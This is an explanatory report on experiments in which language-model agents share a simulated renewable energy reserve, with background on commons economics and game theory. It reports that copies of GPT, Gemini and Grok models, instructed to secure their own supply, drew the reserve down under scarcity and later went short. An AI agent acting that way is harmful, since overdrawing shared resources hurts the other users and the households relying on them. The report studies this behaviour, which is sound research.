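# Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource: do self-interested agents overdraw a common reserve?

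## AI agents that draw on one shared reserve

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents that share a renewable resource, such as a store of energy, a lake full of fish or a pasture, stop taking too much before it runs low. Each agent's job is to look after its own supply. The resource refills if they all take moderately, but if they take too much for too long, less comes back and they run short later. Nobody asks the agents to protect the resource, and in the simplest case they cannot talk to one another.

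In the tests so far, agents told to secure their own supply often overdraw a shared resource when it is scarce, but not when it is plentiful. Overdrawing means taking from the reserve (the stock left at a given moment) faster than it renews, for long enough to reduce later supply. The finding about scarcity comes mainly from one experiment, reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026), in which four copies of one model shared a simulated energy reserve. The reserve held up when the group needed no more than its maximum renewal rate. When the group needed 10 or 20 percent more than that, all three models tested, one each from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, drew the reserve down and later went short themselves.

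The result also varies with the model, the instruction and the group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a harvesting game, some under a selfish instruction and some under a cooperative one. With the cooperative instruction, the strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well in groups of every size from 4 to 256. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they scored only about halfway between the worst and best possible results.

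### Agents, rounds and runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of its situation and replies with an action. Ordinary software carries out the action, works out what changed and sends the model a new description.

The agent's objective comes from its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In the energy experiment, the prompt describes each agent as a "prosumer", someone who both produces and uses electricity, with the objective to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts". In practice, that means covering its demand at night, avoiding expensive imports from the grid and keeping its own battery useful. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but no request to conserve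 or cooperate. The model replies with four amounts of energy (how much to store, contribute, request and do without) and a brief reason.

An agent here is "self-interested" only in that its instructions make its own power supply the goal. The model has no stake of its own in the electricity. The agent may pursue that goal well or badly, and if it leaves itself without power in round 20, it has failed, however much it gained in round 5.

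One pass through the loop is a round. In the energy experiment, a round is a day and a night. All four agents choose without seeing one another's choices, the software applies the choices together, and whatever remains in the reserve carries over. A run is a sequence of rounds from a fresh start, 24 in this experiment. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made ten runs for every model in every condition. They count each run, rather than each decision, as one observation because the four agents share one reserve and each round starts from the state the previous round left.

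In self-play, every agent is a copy of the same model. This makes shortages simple to track, because each one affects the model that caused it. But self-play does not show how a group of different models would behave.

Willis and colleagues instead have the model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which plays all twenty rounds. This makes it practical to run groups of hundreds of agents. The program can react to a falling stock, but only in ways the model planned for before the first round.

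### Common pools, public goods and congestion

The energy reserve is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can use it and what one user takes is gone for the others. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) also requires that it be especially hard to keep users out, as it is with a fishery or a groundwater basin. That definition doesn't depend on who owns the resource, so a pasture is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a village, a government or nobody.

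People contribute to a public good, such as a street light, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The usual problem is that people contribute too little, rather than that they take too much, which is the usual problem with a common pool. Real cases can have both problems at once. The agents in the energy experiment can put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve, so it can run short because they draw too much or because they contribute too little.

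Congestion is different again, because a fixed capacity is overloaded for a while but suffers no lasting damage. In an example close to this from Willis and colleagues, many AI assistants, each working for a different person, call the same online service, which slows down for all of them when too many call at once. If the slowdown is the only harm, full capacity returns as soon as the rush ends. With a renewable reserve, however, the amount left now affects how much it yields later. The energy reserve stops renewing once it is empty, and only new contributions from the agents can restart it.

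### Dilemmas, equilibria and discounting

In a social dilemma, the choice that is best for each person leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. The public goods game in Willis and colleagues is an example. Suppose four players each hold one unit, which they can keep or contribute. The game doubles whatever they contribute and splits it equally among all four. Everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, so each player does better by keeping it, whatever the others do.

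An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If all four players keep their units, they are in equilibrium, because anyone who contributed alone would drop from 1 unit to 0.5. They are not in equilibrium when everyone contributes, since any one player could go from 2 units to 2.5 by keeping instead. An equilibrium can be bad for the group. When everyone keeps, each player gets half of what they would get if everyone contributed.

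With a renewable resource, the same conflict occurs over time. In the harvesting game from the same study, four users might start with a full stock of 16 units. A restrained user takes 2 units and an intensive user takes 4. If all four take 2, the remaining 8 units grow back to 16 by the next round. If all four take 4, the stock is gone and can't grow back.

Now suppose that one user takes 4 units in a single round and everyone shows restraint from then on. The next round opens with 13.5 units instead of 16, and the stock needs several rounds to recover. The user who took more gains 2 units immediately, but all four users lose about 0.7 units each over the recovery. The group's combined loss of about 2.8 units exceeds the 2 units gained, yet the user who took more still ends up about 1.3 units ahead.

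How good the trade is depends on how much later rounds count. Economists express this with a discount factor, or continuation weight, written γ (gamma). It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every round of delay. A kilowatt-hour lost twelve rounds from now counts as 0.54 of a kilowatt-hour lost today if γ is 0.95, and 0.28 if γ is 0.90.

That gap matters for the energy reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do with it under scarcity, and those users preserve it at 0.95 and deplete it at 0.90. The number is used only in the calculation, and the language-model agents never see it. Still, the calculation rules out the explanation that selfish users always deplete what they share.

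### From Hardin's pasture to distributed AI

Self-interest is the easy explanation for the overuse of a shared resource, and it has a long history. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts that in 1832 the political economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on England's common pastures were so "puny and stunted". The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which pictures a herdsman considering whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. He keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons the same way, and "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Taken literally, the two figures cancel out for the group, so ruin occurs only if the pasture is so full that the herds lose more than they gain from another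 animal. Hardin's solution was private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

Ostrom and colleagues reply that such tragedies are real but not inevitable. Hardin's pasture is open access, meaning nobody has an enforced right to keep anyone out, and many actual commons don't work that way. In Mongolia, where herders kept their traditional group property and moved between seasonal pastures, about a tenth of the grassland had degraded. About three quarters had degraded across the Russian border, where the state had imposed collective farms, and more than a third had degraded on the Chinese side, which had collectives and later divided the land among households. In Nepal, irrigation systems that farmers built from mud, stone and trees supported more intensive cropping than government systems of concrete and steel.

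They argue that Hardin's prediction assumes people are selfish, follow no norms and think only about the short term. It fails in field studies and laboratory experiments where people can talk, punish one another or make new rules. Ruth Meinzen-Dick, in *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), credits the irrigation studies with helping to refute the idea of an inevitable tragedy, but adds that cooperation does not always emerge or survive.

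Well before language models existed, Turner (1993) argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems* that the problem would also arise in distributed AI systems, where several AI programs work side by side. Turner adopted the pessimistic version, in which rational agents that use a shared resource near its capacity will inevitably ruin it. He considered conventions, privatization and Hardin's mutual coercion as possible remedies.

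*Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, another paper from that decade, argues that programs can face a public-goods problem even when their designers gave the whole system a single goal, because each program acts on local information that may be uncertain or out of date. A conflict of interest makes the problem worse.

In the energy experiment, the agents are language models, so no programmer writes the rule for how much each one takes. The rule comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and the only way to find out whether such agents limit what they take is to run them.

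### Agents without a communication channel

The energy experiment has no communication channel, so agents cannot send each other messages. The prompt states this explicitly and also rules out trading, side agreements and reputations. Agents affect one another only through the reserve. They see only its current level, its condition and the expected renewal, not its level in the previous round or what other agents drew or contributed.

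This removes most of what helped the herders and irrigators. An agent that holds back cannot tell the others that it is doing so, ask them to do the same or check whether they did. Any other agent can take what it leaves in the reserve. The harvesting game in Willis and colleagues gives players slightly more information, since each learns how many others held back in the last round, but not which ones.

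Such conditions are plausible outside the laboratory. Assistants that work for different people and call the same online service usually have no way to negotiate over its use. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Scene* that messages in teams of robots or vehicles can be costly, unreliable or against policy.

Agents that cannot communicate can have particular trouble coordinating in self-play, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. Yuan and colleagues asked pairs of identical agents to clear eight balls from a table, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. Both agents picked the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. No pair finished the task when the randomness in the model's output was turned off, and labelling one agent the leader and the other the follower did not help.

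A shared reserve should be easier, since the agents can all act the same way. Four copies that each take a moderate amount will sustain it, so their similarity could as easily help as hurt. The copies in the energy experiment overdrew together under scarcity, but it is unclear how much their similarity contributed, because the study included no mixed groups for comparison.

Agents seem to overuse a shared resource less when they can talk to each other. In the GovSim resource games in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), conversation after each harvest reduced overuse by 21 percent. Changing the agents' reasoning steps before they act can also help. Yuan and colleagues raised the agents' total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400 this way.

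## How a reserve renews itself and what self-interest recommends

How much users can safely take from a renewable reserve depends on how much is in it, because the reserve grows out of its own stock. A lake with few fish produces few young. A crowded lake adds few as well, since food and space run short. Ecologists often describe this with logistic growth, in which a stock S with room for at most K grows over one round by

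rS(1 − S/K)

where r is the regeneration rate, the number that sets how fast the stock renews itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their energy reserve the same rule. Real batteries don't breed, so the reserve is really a fishery measured in kilowatt-hours.

The first part of the formula, rS, increases with the stock. The second part, 1 − S/K, shrinks to zero as the stock approaches capacity. Their product is therefore zero when the reserve is empty and when it is full. The slope of the curve, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero at S = K/2, so the reserve renews fastest at half its capacity, which is the sustaining level. Putting K/2 into the formula gives the peak renewal, rK/4 per round.

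In the harshest condition of the energy experiment, K is 60 kilowatt-hours and r is 0.611. Renewal peaks at 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, when the reserve is at 30. It falls to 6.9 when the reserve is at 15 or 45, and to 3.3 at 6 or 54.

A steady draw below peak renewal can last only if the reserve starts high enough. A draw of 8 kilowatt-hours a round equals renewal when the reserve is at about 19 or about 41. The reserve moves towards 41 and stays there if it starts above 19, but the same draw empties it if it starts lower.

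No starting level can sustain a draw above peak renewal indefinitely. The four users in this condition together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round, 20 percent more than that peak. If they draw 11 every round from a start of 30 and nothing else changes, the reserve ends successive rounds at 28.2, 26.3, 24.3, 22.2, 19.7, 16.8, 13.2, 8.4 and 1.9. In the tenth round it can supply only about 3 of the 11 kilowatt-hours they need.

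The reserve loses 1.8 kilowatt-hours in the first round and 6.6 in the ninth, although no agent draws more than before. Each loss leaves less stock to grow from, which makes the next loss bigger. The decline is hard to see early on, because in the third round the reserve still renews by 9.0 kilowatt-hours, almost the maximum.

The reserve also recovers slowly, and would need seven rounds without any draws to get from 1.9 kilowatt-hours back above 30. Preventing the decline takes much less restraint, since the users could hold the reserve at 30 by cutting their combined draw by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, less than half a kilowatt-hour each. Whether a self-interested user makes that cut depends on who gets to use the energy it saves.

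### Gordon's fishery and Scott's sole owner

Economists first worked through this problem for fishing. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people called "depletion" or "overexploitation" reflected the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, meaning no income beyond the cost of harvesting them.

A made-up fishing ground shows why the rent disappears. Each boat costs 10 a season to run and lands fish worth 30, minus 2 for every boat on the ground. With five boats, each lands 20 and clears 10, so the fleet earns 50, the most it can. If a sixth boat arrives, every boat lands 18. The newcomer clears 8, but each of the other five earns 2 less, so the fleet's total profit falls by 2. Boats keep arriving until there are ten, when each lands exactly the 10 it costs to run and no rent is left. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy,"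 Gordon wrote, in a passage that Karpoff (2021) quotes in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*.

Gordon describes a loss of value, which Karpoff stresses can occur while plenty of fish remain. Hardin's tragedy is the physical ruin of the resource. The two often occur together, but a group can waste the benefits of a shared resource without exhausting it.

Karpoff also explains that one careful user can't fix an open fishery, because a fisher who holds back can't stop others from coming in. In 1919, two US government biologists made the same point about Alaskan salmon canners, writing that whatever one canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

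Gordon had compared the open fishery with one under a single owner. In 1955, Anthony Scott pointed out that, on Gordon's assumptions, an owner who cares only about the current season ends up with the same result as the open fishery. *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), from the fisheries economists' association NAAFE, credits him with showing that the two outcomes differ only when the owner considers how this season's harvest affects later ones.

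Taking one more fish today reduces future catches. A far-sighted sole owner bears all of that loss, while one of four equal users bears roughly a quarter. In a fishery that anyone can join, each fisher bears almost none of it, because someone else would have taken any fish they spared.

Scott's point also means that nobody can tell from an empty fishery alone whether its users were competing or not thinking ahead. The same is true of an empty energy reserve.

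However, Gordon's assumption of free entry doesn't fit the energy experiment well, because the reserve has four users and no newcomers. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, distinguish open access, where new users keep arriving as long as there is a profit to make, from a resource with a fixed set of users. The experiment's "open-access benchmark" is open only in the sense that each user acts in its own interest.

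### The great fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980) introduced the classic model of a fixed group in *The Great Fish War*, with disputes over international fishing rights in mind. Their model has two users, and later work extended it to any number n.

If x is the stock at the start of a season, the stock at the start of the next is

(x − total catch)^α

with α between 0 and 1. The scale is such that an unfished stock settles at 1, and a smaller α means faster regrowth. A user values a catch c at its logarithm, ln c, so a 1 percent larger catch is worth the same whether the catch is big or small. Later catches are discounted, and the fish-war literature writes the discount factor as β, where the energy study writes γ.

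The solution depends on what a slightly larger stock is worth. Suppose every user takes a fixed share of the stock each season, as they do in the equilibrium. If the stock is 1 percent larger today, today's catch is 1 percent larger, next season's is α percent larger, the one after that α² percent, and so on. Discounted by β each season, these gains add up to 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − αβ). If αβ is 0.9, the total is 10. Fish left in the water add to catches only from next season, so the first term drops out, and a 1 percent increase in what remains after the catch is worth 9 times as much as a 1 percent increase in today's catch.

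A user therefore does best by leaving nine fish for every fish it takes. If it left more, it could gain by catching another, and if it left fewer, it would lose more later than it gained now.

A planner who sets everyone's catch applies this rule to the total. For every fish that the four users catch between them, nine stay in the water, so the share left is 0.90, or αβ in general. A rival applies the rule only to its own catch and takes the others' catches as given. The stock then splits into 13 equal parts, with one for each of the four users and nine left over. The share left is 9/13, or about 0.69. For n rivals the general formula is

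αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ)

This matches the result in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025), where each of n users with ordinary discounting takes a share of 1/(n + αβ/(1 − αβ)), here 1/13. It also matches the two-user formula in *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields* (Amir, 2001).

The difference between 0.90 and 0.69 compounds every season. With β at 0.95 and α at about 0.947, whose product is 0.9, the planner's stock settles at 15 percent of its unfished level and the rivals' stock at about 0.13 percent. Each rival at first catches three times as much as the planner would allow, but eventually catches only about 1/37 as much.

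Still, the rivals' stock never reaches zero, and Akao and Sorger describe this kind of path as sustainable. The model more or less guarantees this outcome. Users value a catch by its logarithm, which is minus infinity at zero, so no user will risk a season without a catch. The stock also grows by a larger and larger factor as it shrinks. A logistic reserve with r = 0.611, by contrast, can't grow by more than 61 percent in a round, however low it gets.

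The fish war model also has no level of patience at which the outcome changes abruptly. If β falls from 0.95 to 0.90 in this example, the share that rivals leave falls gradually, from 0.69 to 0.59. The model explains why rivals take more than a planner would, but economists needed other models to explain why users might exhaust a resource altogether.

### When self-interested users keep a resource alive

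The users in the fish war base their catch only on the current stock. Game theorists call such a rule Markovian. It suits the energy experiment because the agents there have no record of earlier rounds.

Rules of this kind don't always lead to overuse. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) characterises all the equilibria in such rules for games like the fish war, and gives an example in which self-interested users take too little and keep a larger stock than would be best for them. In every case, though, the users end up with less total benefit than they could have had, so an inefficient equilibrium is a much safer prediction than an empty resource.

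Users can do better when their catches don't depend on the size of the stock. Amir reports that when each user in the fish war commits at the start to a fixed schedule of catches, the equilibrium is efficient. The answer to Scott's question about who bears the future cost explains why. A user who leaves extra fish gets the whole benefit if the others follow fixed schedules, because they won't catch more in response. If the others adjust their catches to the stock, they take a share of the extra fish. Few real users could commit to such a schedule, though.

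Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, worked out when self-interested users will actually race to empty a resource. In his model, n identical users harvest continuously. Each can take at most k per unit of time, and together they can take more than the resource's fastest growth. The stock x grows at a rate F(x), a hump-shaped curve of which logistic growth is one example. Users discount the future at a rate δ, so a higher δ means less patience. U(c) is the value of harvesting at rate c, and x₁ is the stock that an efficient group would settle at. The race to zero is an equilibrium if and only if

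U′(k) ≥ [U(k) − U(0)] / [nk − F(x₁)] × e^(−δT)

where T is the time the users need to empty the stock from x₁ at full speed.

The left side is what a user gains by harvesting slightly more when already at the limit. The right side is what the user would gain by leaving that amount in the stock while everyone else harvests as fast as possible. The resource would last slightly longer, so the user could harvest a little more at the end, and this gain is discounted for the delay. If the discounted gain is worth less than harvesting now, no user has a reason to slow down alone.

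Sorger shows that any one of three circumstances is enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions about U:

- The users are impatient enough. It suffices that δ is at least as high as the growth rate of a nearly empty resource.
- There are enough users.
- Each user can harvest fast enough.

Patient users can therefore still race if there are many of them or they are very capable. Even where the condition for a race holds, there are also infinitely many equilibria in which the stock survives if F(x₁) > nδx₁ > 0, which roughly means that the resource grows quickly compared with the users' impatience and their number.

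Both conditions can hold at once. In one of Sorger's examples, growth is x(1 − x), δ is 0.1, k is 0.5, and U is the square root of the harvest. In equilibrium, three users can either race to exhaust the stock or settle at a positive stock. An efficient group would keep the stock at 0.45, but in every equilibrium where the stock survives, it settles below 0.35. With two users and a resource that grows a fifth as fast, racing to exhaust the stock is no longer an equilibrium.

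A sole owner three times as impatient as the users would also choose a stock of 0.35. In general, the stock in these equilibria is below what a sole owner with n times the users' discount rate would keep. A group of fairly patient rivals can therefore leave as little stock as one very impatient owner would.

The stock can also take a long time to reach that level. If it starts high enough, in some equilibria it stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before it drops. Sorger's journal version (1998) adds that the users' payoffs can come arbitrarily close to the efficient ones. A short experiment might not distinguish such a group from one that will conserve the resource permanently.

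Sorger's conditions don't carry over directly to the energy reserve, because its users gain nothing from energy beyond what they need and heavy use damages its capacity. For a reserve that can grow by 61 percent a round, his impatience condition would require a continuation weight of roughly 0.6 or lower. But in a computation specific to the energy reserve, self-interested users already deplete it at 0.90, a result that doesn't follow from his theorem.

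Whether a resource survives also depends on the cost of harvesting it. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018), in *Harvesting the Commons*, find that an unmanaged resource escapes destruction if the population is small relative to that cost. Drawing on the energy reserve costs its users nothing, so the reserve lacks this protection.

### Memory, threats and the folk theorem

Users who can see what the others did can also protect a resource by making their restraint conditional. Each takes the efficient amount as long as everyone else does, and if anyone takes more, they all return permanently to the ordinary rivalry. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that if players care enough about the future, such threats can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone.

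The basic theorem covers a game that repeats unchanged, but a shared stock changes from round to round. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, extended the idea to the fish war and gave conditions under which threats can support efficient use. The threat of rivalry is credible because rivalry is itself an equilibrium, so carrying out the threat is in each user's interest.

In the four-user example with β at 0.95, the threat is more than strong enough to deter cheating. Under the planner's rule, each user takes 2.5 percent of the stock. A cheater does best by taking 9.25 percent once. The extra catch, less the damage to the stock, raises the cheater's discounted utility by about 0.6, but the permanent return to rivalry lowers it by about 23.5.

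This works only if the users put enough weight on the future, can tell when someone has cheated, and expect the others to respond. The agents in the energy experiment can't tell when someone has cheated, so however patient they were, they couldn't use Cave's strategies as he describes them.

Without such threats, agreements are fragile. Alderborn and Marín-Solano recount an earlier result that, in the fish war with ordinary discounting, no coalition of more than two users is stable when all users choose at once, because a member gains by leaving while the rest conserve. Surprisingly, they find that a strong enough bias towards the present can make a coalition of all users stable.

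The theory alone predicts very little. Akao and Sorger prove that practically any smooth path of resource use, sustainable or not, is an equilibrium for some choice of payoffs and a low enough discount factor. What self-interest recommends for a particular reserve therefore depends on how the reserve grows and on its users' payoffs, their patience and what they can see.

### What people do

In dynamic laboratory versions of these games, where the resource carries over from round to round, researchers such as Vespa (2020) compare people's choices with two calculated outcomes, the best one for the group and an equilibrium among self-interested users. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adopted this approach for language models.

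Their review of the laboratory work also identifies two things that make people take more: uncertainty about the size of the resource and differences between the participants. Neither can explain any overuse in the energy experiment, because the agents see the exact level of the reserve and all have the same needs and equipment. Scarcity has a less consistent effect on people, who may take either more or less as a resource gets scarcer.

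Evidence on patience from working fishers is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study of Brazilian shrimp fishermen in which the impatient ones used gear more likely to overexploit the fishing grounds. They also cite a suggestion that the collapses of Canadian cod and Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and 1980s were partly due to regulators who gave too much weight to the present. In their model, impatience also leads to a smaller stock. If four rivals halve the weight they give to everything after the current season, they leave 53 percent of the stock instead of 69 percent.

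In Zanzibar, however, another study found that impatient fishermen exploited the fishery less, possibly because they invested less in equipment and so caught less.

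## An experiment with four agents and a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulate a small neighbourhood where four households with solar panels share one energy store. Each household also has its own battery and a language-model agent that manages its energy. Engineers study real shared-storage schemes, and *Three Network Design Problems for Community Energy Storage* (2024) treats shared storage as a possible alternative to a separate battery in every home.

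The four households are identical. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours of solar energy by day and needs 10 at night. Of those 10, 7 are fixed and 3 are flexible, meaning the agent can switch them off, which the researchers call curtailment. An agent that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short at night, so the four households together need 11 from the reserve.

Since 3 is slightly more than 2.75, a household can get by without the reserve if it gives up nearly all its flexible demand every night. It can also buy from the grid at a high price. Losing the reserve therefore doesn't cause a blackout, but it permanently leaves households worse off.

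All the agents in a run are copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, the GPT model is a small, fast model for high-volume work and for narrow tasks that larger models can delegate to it. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes the Gemini model as the fastest and most cost-efficient in its series. Grok 4.3 is less of a budget choice. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026) describes it as xAI's latest reasoning model as of May.

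In most runs, the models worked at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. xAI's *Reasoning*, a guide for developers, recommends low effort for general agent work and high effort for very hard problems. One of the six conditions repeated the harshest scarcity level at high effort. Each of the three models had ten runs in each condition, for a total of 180 runs and 17,280 individual decisions.

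### A day and a night

Once the agents have submitted their four amounts, the software works through them in a fixed order.

During the day, the agent's surplus goes into its own battery or the reserve, in the proportions it chose. The reserve loses 5 percent of every contribution. It also renews itself by logistic growth, so that by evening it holds

S_day = min(κH, S + rS(1 − S/κH) + 0.95G)

where S is the level at the start of the round, r the regeneration rate and G the total the agents contributed. The reserve's original capacity, κ, is 60 kilowatt-hours. H is its "health", the fraction of that capacity that still works, so κH takes the place of K in the logistic formula. The "min" means that the reserve can't hold more than its working capacity.

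At night, the software first switches off the flexible demand the agent chose to curtail. The household's battery then covers as much of the rest as it can, and the household draws on the reserve last. An agent may request less than it still needs but not more, so it can't stockpile shared energy or exaggerate its need to get a bigger share.

If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, every agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for. Suppose the reserve holds 8 kilowatt-hours and each of the four agents requests 2.75. Each receives 2 from the reserve, and the grid supplies the missing 0.75 as fallback energy. Any energy left in the reserve carries over to the next day.

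Under these rules, contributing to the reserve does not help by itself. An agent that contributes 1 kilowatt-hour has 1 less in its battery, so it needs 1 more from another source that night. If it draws that amount from the reserve, the reserve ends the round 0.05 kilowatt-hours lower than if the agent had stored the energy. The contribution helps only if the agent curtails or buys from the grid instead of drawing the energy back out.

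### How heavy use wears down capacity

The reserve also ages, somewhat like a battery. Each kilowatt-hour contributed or drawn lowers its capacity by 0.01 kilowatt-hours. If the households draw 11 kilowatt-hours in a night, that lowers capacity by only 0.11 kilowatt-hours out of 60.

Running the reserve low does more damage than ordinary use. The rules set a safe floor at 30 percent of working capacity, or 18 kilowatt-hours when the reserve is new. If the reserve ends the night below that floor, its capacity falls by a further 3 percent of the shortfall. An empty reserve loses about 0.54 kilowatt-hours of capacity a night this way, roughly five times the wear from an ordinary night's use.

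The reserve regains lost capacity slowly, at most 6 percent of it per round. It regains less under heavy use or when it is below the safe floor, and nothing when it is empty. Health never drops below 60 percent.

Lost capacity also lowers peak renewal, which is proportional to capacity. In the harshest condition, a reserve at 90 percent health renews by at most 8.25 kilowatt-hours a round instead of 9.17. But over 24 rounds, wear matters much less than the level of the reserve.

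### What the agents know

In the prompt, the researchers warn every agent that the reserve is finite and that heavy use lowers its future capacity "for everyone, including you". But they also ask each agent to limit curtailment.

That request works against conservation, because curtailment is the least harmful way to spare the reserve. An agent has reason to curtail only if it sees that a little curtailment now prevents a lot later. The researchers don't tell it how much worse a kilowatt-hour of grid energy is than one of curtailment, although they count grid energy as twice as bad in their own benchmark calculations.

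Each agent sees the current state of the reserve, the round number, and its own surplus, demand and battery charge. The researchers withhold the history of the reserve, the other agents' actions, the length of the run, the sustaining level, the location of the safe floor and how the group's need compares with peak renewal.

Hiding the length of the run removes an obvious reason to drain the reserve, since an agent that knew it was in the last round would have nothing to save for.

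The description of renewal has a more troubling gap. Agents read that the reserve gets "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". Under logistic growth, this is true only while the reserve is at least half full. Below that level, the reserve renews more slowly the emptier it gets, even though it has more room. An agent that took the description literally would expect a drained reserve to refill quickly. The expected renewal it was shown would shrink from round to round, but it could not notice the decline without a record of earlier figures.

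Even so, the agents have enough information to conserve the reserve. They know that there are four of them and how much the reserve is about to renew. If each requests no more than a quarter of the expected renewal, the reserve ends the night at least as high as it began the day. In the opening round of the harshest condition, expected renewal is 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so each agent could request up to 2.29. An agent can follow this rule without any history or knowledge of the sustaining level, but it has to leave energy in the reserve without knowing whether the others will.

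People in comparable experiments have had more help. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* describes one in which groups of four harvested a resource with a similar growth curve for 14 rounds, also without knowing when the experiment would end. They could talk face to face at any time, and groups that did so typically discussed the best stock size and agreed how much each member should take.

However, the agents' lack of memory may not be a handicap. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Even a minimal memory of past play sharply reduced cooperation, and with longer memories the agents scattered and defected. The model's written reasoning about its memories also became more negative as the memories grew longer. That game is played in pairs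 and has no shared stock, so the result may not apply to the energy agents, but it is a reason not to assume that a history would have helped them.

The sparse design follows a method that several of the same researchers set out in April in *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026). They argue that whoever builds a system chooses what its agents can see, remember and tell one another. To find out which choices lead to a harmful group outcome, they propose producing that outcome in a simple setting and then changing one feature at a time. The energy experiment varies scarcity and holds memory, visibility and communication fixed, so it can't show which of those three would have changed the result.

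### From plenty to scarcity

The households' need stays at 11 kilowatt-hours a round in the four main conditions, and only the regeneration rate r changes. The researchers chose r to give four values of the demand-to-yield ratio ρ, which is the group's need divided by the peak renewal of a reserve at full health.

| Condition | ρ | r | Need (kWh a round) | Peak renewal (kWh a round) | Shortfall per agent (kWh a round) |
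|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 0.8 | 0.917 | 11.0 | 13.75 | none |
| Threshold | 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.0 | 11.00 | none |
| Scarcity | 1.1 | 0.667 | 11.0 | 10.00 | 0.25 |
| Higher scarcity | 1.2 | 0.611 | 11.0 | 9.17 | 0.46 |
| Fast renewal | 1.2 | 0.900 | 16.2 | 13.50 | 0.68 |

Every run in the main conditions starts with the reserve at 30 kilowatt-hours, its sustaining level. At that point the reserve is undamaged and renews at its maximum rate.

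The plentiful condition is a negative control, a version of the experiment without scarcity. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to experimental researchers' practice of running a version of the test without the factor they think matters. Any effect that still appears must have another cause. If the agents emptied the reserve even when it could easily supply them, the likely cause would be the prompt, the format of the decisions or a general tendency to request too much.

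A negative control is informative only if everything else stays the same, which is nearly true here. The agents read the same prompt, face the same four choices and have the same needs. The only difference in the opening description is the expected renewal, which is 13.75 kilowatt-hours instead of 9.17.

The threshold condition is a stricter test because a steady draw of 11 equals peak renewal, so if the reserve drops below 30 kilowatt-hours, it will keep falling unless the agents cut back.

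Lowering the regeneration rate lowers peak renewal below the group's need, but it also makes the reserve recover more slowly from any dip. Either effect could explain why a reserve runs down in the scarce conditions. The fast-renewal condition separates the two effects by setting r at 0.90, almost as high as in the plentiful condition, and raising the need to 16.2 kilowatt-hours to keep ρ at 1.2. If the reserve runs down there too, slow recovery can't be the whole explanation.

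### What restraint would cost

Scarcity in this experiment is mild. At a ρ of 1.2, an agent covers its share of the shortfall by curtailing 0.46 kilowatt-hours, which is about 15 percent of its flexible demand and less than 5 percent of its total nighttime use.

That is enough to preserve the reserve for the whole run, even with wear. The batteries start with 2.5 kilowatt-hours each, so the households hardly need the reserve on the first night, and it rises to about 39 kilowatt-hours. If all four agents store all their surplus and curtail 0.46 every night, the reserve then slowly falls to about 31 kilowatt-hours by the end of the 24th round. By then, wear has lowered the sustaining level to about 29, so the reserve never falls below it.

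Four agents that store their surplus but never curtail would take the reserve below its sustaining level in round 5 and empty it in round 14. (The simpler calculation, where the reserve runs short in round 10, leaves out the charge in the batteries.) From round 14 on, each household would have to curtail or buy 2.75 kilowatt-hours every night.

Households do better when everyone in the group shows restraint. Over the full run, a household in the restrained group goes without 11 kilowatt-hours. A household in the unrestrained group goes without about 28, all in the last 11 nights, and is left with an empty reserve.

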